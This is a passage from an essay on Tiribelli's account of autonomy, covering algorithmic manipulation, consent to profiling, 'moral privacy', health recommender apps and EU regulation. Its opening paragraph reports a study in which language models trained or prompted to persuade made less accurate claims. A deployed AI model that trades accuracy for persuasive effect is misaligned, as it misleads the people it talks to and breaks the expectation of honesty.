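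Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found much less benefit from personal data in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point to the average change in attitude. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to pack its answers with information, had a much larger effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

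These results give Tiribelli's argument only limited support. In both studies people had a conversation about a public issue, which is very different from an upsetting advert that interrupts a song. The researchers did not look for a participant's illness or wait until she was anxious. A change of attitude also does not prove that endorsement was suspended, since an autonomous person should change her mind when she hears a good argument. If anything, the success of information-heavy answers suggests that people were responding to what looked like reasons, some of which were false.

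If fear suspends people's endorsement of their own reasons, then once the fear has passed they should disown the choices they made under its influence more often than their other choices. Researchers could test this by asking them a week later, though by then some people would have invented reasons for what they did.

### Harm without a manipulator

In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) disagrees with the many philosophers who would describe the cancer case as manipulation, because standard accounts of manipulation require an intention or a manipulative attitude, and it is unclear who would have either. Philosophers dispute whether companies or algorithms can have intentions, and each employee may truthfully say that she never meant to exploit anybody.

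Graff instead argues that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could have refrained. He compares this to a landlord exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong whatever the landlord intended and whether or not a particular person gets cancer. Tiribelli doesn't require intent either, since she counts accidental interference, but she does require that endorsement fail. Graff requires only a substantial risk that people will be less autonomous than they otherwise would have been.

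Graff gives the example of Alice, who has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. One night her feed shows her friends at parties, then an advert for concert tickets. She feels dissatisfied with her life, invites a friend and buys two tickets. Nothing has stopped her from thinking, and she has a real reason to go, since she vaguely likes the band. But if this happens evening after evening, she will never learn French. Graff holds that autonomy requires people both to respond to good reasons and to make choices that fit their wider commitments, and Alice is falling short of the second requirement.

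This describes the recovering anorexia patient better than Tiribelli's theory of suspension does. It also allows that some appeals to emotion are harmless. Graff discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Noggle in which someone describes starving children vividly so that the listener will give their suffering its proper weight. That may be fine, but it is more troubling if the speaker knows the listener has already thought carefully about where to give and settled on protecting nature.

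Graff says his examples are mostly illustrations and leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work. His comparison with asbestos works only if people are generally better able to run their own lives when they aren't using these feeds. He thinks they are, because algorithms can target individual weaknesses in a way that everyday life doesn't. He cites an internal Facebook document, leaked in 2017, which described detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target adverts. The document supports Tiribelli's claim that platforms can infer when someone is vulnerable, but doesn't measure how much more easily a platform can steer people at those moments.

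## Consent, privacy and what AI systems must respect

Companies usually answer objections to profiling by saying that users agreed to it. The standard model of informed consent comes from medicine, where a doctor discloses what a treatment involves and the patient understands it and agrees voluntarily. Her choice must be free of undue influence, according to TU Braunschweig's *New paper*, an announcement of research on AI in clinical trials.

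Suppose Anna gets a better consent screen than most platforms offer. The company tells her in plain words that it will record what she reads, compare her with similar people and pick posts she is likely to click. She understands this, could refuse and still use the service, and accepts because she wants less junk in her feed.

Six months later, every post she sees is about filial duty. The software has also inferred from her late-night searches that she is afraid her father will fall while he is alone. It shows her videos of old men lying at the foot of the stairs, followed by adverts for stairlifts.

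### What consent misses

The company could not have disclosed this inference when Anna signed up, because she hadn't searched for anything yet. Tiribelli points out in *Oltre la privacy informazionale* (2022) that people know little about the data companies observe or infer about them, since companies produce these data without involving them.

A better notice would do even less about the narrowing of what Anna sees. The company could ask her to renew her consent every month, but she wouldn't know which posts she wasn't being shown. By the sixth month, she would also have spent half a year reading that good daughters take their fathers in, which could influence whether she consents.

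A carer's consent to profiling also affects carers who refused. If 900 of 1,000 carers accept, the software can learn from their data that people who search for grab rails at night tend to click on frightening videos. It can then show those videos to one of the other 100 as soon as she makes the same search, without keeping any profile of her.

Anna can agree to profiling without endorsing the reasons that later move her to act. Her consent on a calm afternoon isn't evidence that she reflected before buying a stairlift in a panic at two in the morning.

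### What Tiribelli says about consent

Tiribelli (2023), in *The AI Ethics Principle of Autonomy in Health Recommender Systems*, criticises an assumption behind consent, though she does not discuss consent by name. The assumption is that autonomy amounts to "informational self-determination", so people become more autonomous as they get more information about their health and more control over it. She replies that someone can have both and still face options that don't fit what they care about.

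In *Moral and Legal Autonomy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Tiribelli and G. Riva distinguish moral autonomy, which people exercise by implicitly endorsing a motive, from legal autonomy, which they exercise through explicit consent. They argue that AI systems can suspend moral autonomy and bypass the conditions that make legal autonomy valid. Anna's consent, for example, may be legally sound even when her endorsement fails.

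Elsewhere Tiribelli mostly criticises inadequate consent. In a footnote to her thesis, she reports the objection that people can hardly give meaningful consent to big data analysis. Tiribelli and Calvaresi (2024), in *Rethinking Health Recommender Systems for Active Aging*, write that consent forms are often so long and confusing that people accept them blindly. They want designers to adapt the forms to each user's abilities.

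Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, discuss how language models could support informed consent in medicine. They cite philosophical work that holds that autonomous decisions depend on epistemic and social supports. A model that explains a choice can also steer it, so the safeguards TU Braunschweig reports for clinical trials include neutral communication by default and a ban on framing meant to recruit. But these measures improve the moment of consent, and Anna's consent was already close to ideal.

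Tiribelli and Calvaresi also accept that people may knowingly give up some autonomy for other benefits. They don't say whether that choice excuses everything that follows from it. One can infer an answer from the thesis, where even justified interference remains a restriction. On this reading, Anna's consent would help justify the profiling, but the company would still owe her an explanation, and her consent would justify less the further the effects went beyond what she could have foreseen.

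### Three layers of privacy

Tiribelli's own remedy is a right to "moral privacy", which she adds to two existing ideas of privacy.

Tiribelli first considers Luciano Floridi's informational privacy, which protects a person's identity. Floridi holds that people are constituted by their information, so "my data" is more like "my hand" than "my car". Someone can violate this privacy by taking a person's information or by forcing unwanted information on her, because either may change who she is without her consent. Floridi extends the protection to groups, including ones that software creates, such as everyone who visited a park on a particular day during the pandemic. Tiribelli adopts the protection but not the claim that people are literally made of information. She finds it too broad for her purpose, since it covers facts about Anna's hand as well as her promises.

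The legal scholar Neil Richards offers a narrower idea, intellectual privacy, which protects people while they develop thoughts they aren't ready to share. It requires freedom of thought, spaces to think in, reading without being watched, and confidential conversation. Amazon's Kindle records which passages a reader underlines and rereads. Librarians may know similar things about their patrons, but they have a professional duty to keep them secret, and Richards wants search engines and online bookshops to have the same duty. He also wants to stop prosecutors from using someone's reading habits to prove a motive, since people often read to fantasize.

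Tiribelli shows why a third layer is necessary with the example of a married person who feels a passion for someone else but renounces it to keep a promise of fidelity. The desire is part of what Tiribelli calls intellectual identity, which includes private thoughts and fantasies. Fidelity is part of moral identity, because the person has endorsed this value and acted on it.

A married man might look at a former lover's photographs on ten evenings and decide against it on thirty others. The platform would record the ten visits, but it couldn't distinguish the thirty refusals from evenings when he didn't think of her. A profile that marks him as open to an affair might therefore predict his clicks well and still describe his moral identity as the opposite of what it is.

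Better software might detect the refusals, for instance if he blocks her account, so Tiribelli can't rely on the claim that endorsement is undetectable. Her better argument is that a company shouldn't shape his surroundings around a desire he has decided not to act on. The example is unusually clear because his conduct matches his values. If he endorsed fidelity and kept having affairs, his moral identity would be much less obvious.

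Intellectual privacy would not be enough for Anna either. A library that kept every loan secret but stocked only books praising dutiful daughters would give its readers intellectual privacy but very little to choose from. Moral privacy is meant to protect both the variety of people's options and their ability to endorse one of them. "Privacy" is an odd name for a right to encounter other people's values, because privacy normally keeps other people out. Tiribelli can use the word only because she follows Floridi in treating privacy as protection for who a person is becoming.

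### What moral privacy demands

Tiribelli does not ask companies to stop profiling or recommending. She wants them to stop using individuals and groups as means to goals set by others, which includes running tests on people to find out what drives their choices. The thesis turns this into three rules, which she calls axioms:

1. Companies must remove immoral interference. Their profiles must be accurate, and people must be able to see their own profile, learn which correlations produced it and what it gives or denies them, and then correct or delete it.
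2. Users must be able to regulate moral interference. Even when a profile is accurate, the user decides whether the software may use it.
3. Software must treat users with a doctor's or lawyer's confidentiality. If it infers an illness, trauma or weakness, it must inform the user, and nobody may sell, share or disclose the inference. If she removes it, the software can't treat the removal as another clue about her.

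Under these rules, Anna could learn that the software had classed her as a devoted daughter who is anxious about falls. Tiribelli thinks such disclosure can prompt people to reflect, because they may see tendencies in their profiles that they don't want to strengthen.

But the second rule is another form of consent. If Anna likes her profile, she will leave it on and her feed will stay uniform. The rule gives people a way out of moral echo chambers but does not prevent them, contrary to the claim in the thesis. In *Oltre la privacy informazionale*, Tiribelli fixes this by making variety a separate requirement, so software must keep a minimum of it however it classifies someone.

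She also tightens the third rule there. Banning the sale and disclosure of a sensitive inference still leaves the platform free to use it, so she adds that systems must not exploit such inferences for other parties' goals. She considers it unrealistic to regulate everything algorithms infer, but thinks regulators can control what companies do with the results.

Tiribelli doesn't discuss how the duty to inform could harm the patients it should protect. A message about possible cancer could terrify a patient, and the software may be wrong. Doctors learn how to break bad news, but she doesn't explain how software would do it.

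She also wants developers to look for patterns in synthetic data, artificial records that copy the statistical properties of real data without describing real people. This would reduce experiments on users. But synthetic data can't establish that a profile is true of Anna, and it may reproduce the biases in the real data unless somebody decides which ones to remove.

The people who must apply the rules, whom Tiribelli calls "champions of moral freedom", are mainly designers, the companies they work for, and institutional decision-makers. She thinks designers can explain which correlations led to a label without publishing their code or revealing trade secrets. Public institutions should apply the rules when choosing software for areas such as justice and healthcare, and should exclude a system if its provider can't meet a person's request. They should also help people bring complaints, because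 fighting a technology company takes money and effort. Without that help, someone who has just been refused a loan would get little use from a right to contest their profile.

### An app for healthy ageing

Tiribelli has written about health recommender systems, which suggest meals, exercise, sleep and medication times, often to older people. Advice to eat five meals and walk 10,000 steps a day may be sound in general but still conflict with how someone lives, for example if she fasts during Ramadan. People in this position may ignore the app, try to fool it, or lose confidence and withdraw.

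In her article on these systems, Tiribelli sets two requirements, authenticity and social recognition. Authenticity means that the options must include what the user values most and that the user can endorse them on reflection. Social recognition is the support from other people that sustains the user's self-respect and self-trust. Tiribelli and Calvaresi add competency, the mental and physical abilities a person needs to understand advice and act on it.

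An app built on these ideas might start by interviewing Yusuf, an imaginary 72-year-old who wants to lower his blood pressure, and learn that he fasts during Ramadan and eats with his family after sunset. It would treat both as fixed and arrange its advice around them, moving his walk from noon to the evening and his water to the hours between sunset and dawn. If the fast conflicted with a health goal, the app would explain the problem in terms he could follow, as Tiribelli and Calvaresi recommend. It would then offer to introduce him to people who share his health goal and his commitment to fasting. He would choose whom to meet and could leave the group. Nobody would be allowed to use his interview answers to sell him things.

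Bonicalzi and colleagues suggest that health recommenders might even increase autonomy, and Yusuf's app is a plausible example. But like the feed that worried Tiribelli in Anna's case, the app learns what he values, offers options that fit, and surrounds him with similar people. Tiribelli says such apps shouldn't reshape preferences the user finds meaningful. Tiribelli and Calvaresi recognise that grouping similar people can create "epistemic bubbles", and they propose letting users choose their own circles and opt out.

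Tiribelli could reply that people don't rely on a blood pressure app to find out what to value, whereas Anna may rely on her feed for that. This reply is a reconstruction, but Tiribelli needs a distinction like this because a system can't always both fit a person's values and expose her to other values. Neither health paper tests a design on users, so nobody knows yet whether people like Yusuf would walk more or feel more in charge of their lives.

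### What EU law covers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. This covers much of Tiribelli's second rule, since Anna can refuse profiling even when her profile is accurate. But the requirement does not guarantee varied options. If she follows ten accounts that all praise dutiful daughters, a chronological feed of their posts will be as uniform as the profiled one. Platforms may also keep the profiled feed as the default.

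The same law bans platforms from targeting adverts through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health data. This covers part of the third rule, but it doesn't apply to ordinary recommended posts. In *Oltre la privacy informazionale*, Tiribelli argues that companies can avoid data protection law by putting someone in a "sad people" category instead of inferring that they have depression. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in August 2022, when it ruled that data that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait can count as sensitive.

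The AI Act comes closer to protecting endorsement. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both clauses apply whether distorting behaviour is a system's purpose or only its effect, which fits Tiribelli's view that interference can be accidental.

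Even so, the ban would not cover many of her cases. A system that maximises clicks and happens to favour frightening pictures may not be using a "purposefully manipulative" technique. Anna's fear for her father is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, and buying a stairlift she doesn't need may not count as significant harm. The ban would be even harder to apply to a feed that slowly narrows her values, because such a feed need not distort any particular decision.

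Neither law generally forbids companies from treating people as means to goals set by others. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to mental health and public discourse. But Machidon argues in *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) that current rules mostly concern transparency and risk assessment and don't require structural changes to systems built to maximise engagement.

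### Would the proposal work?

Somebody has to decide what counts as moral variety. Suppose five posts in Anna's feed tell her to take her father in because God commands it, and five because she owes him gratitude. The feed contains two values if the posts are sorted by reason, but only one if they are sorted by what they recommend. Tiribelli's definition favours sorting by reason, but then a platform could satisfy it with a feed that always gives the same advice. She says the synthetic data used for training should reflect many cultures, practices and values, but doesn't say who would choose them. If the company chooses, it gains more power over its users' moral outlook, and a government might abuse the same power. One option in the spirit of her thesis would be to let several independent groups publish ways of sorting posts, and let Anna see and change the one in use.

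On Tiribelli's own account, imposing variety is also a form of interference. If a platform adds posts about careers to Anna's feed for her own good, it is still shaping her options from outside. It may also violate informational privacy, which protects people from unwanted information. The second rule seems to let Anna refuse the extra posts, but some would seemingly have to stay to meet the variety requirement. Tiribelli does not say which should prevail.

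Tiribelli's favourite example, Gobo, suggests that Anna should be able to refuse. Gobo was an experimental social media and news aggregator from the MIT Center for Civic Media, where Tiribelli held her fellowship. It showed people how it had classified them and aimed to give them control. If user control comes first, moral privacy guarantees Anna the chance to see varied options and allows her to turn it down. That is easier to reconcile with freedom, but a lot would then depend on the default setting, because many people never change their settings.

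The hardest requirement for a business is the ban on treating people as means. Kant's principle forbids treating people *merely* as means, and Tiribelli sometimes uses that weaker wording. Without the word "merely", no company could meet the requirement, since even a bakery has goals its customers didn't set. Tiribelli objects above all to companies that pursue clicks or profit in ways that harm people's identities. A subscription app that keeps Yusuf as a customer by helping him on his own terms could meet the weaker requirement, while a platform that times stairlift adverts for when Anna is afraid would not.

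Tiribelli concedes that her rules may reduce profits at first, but she expects people to use technology more once they feel recognised and protected. She offers no evidence for this, and it is least likely to hold where companies profit most from frightening people. Designers at those companies would be working against their employers' interests, and most of the burden would fall on her institutional champions.
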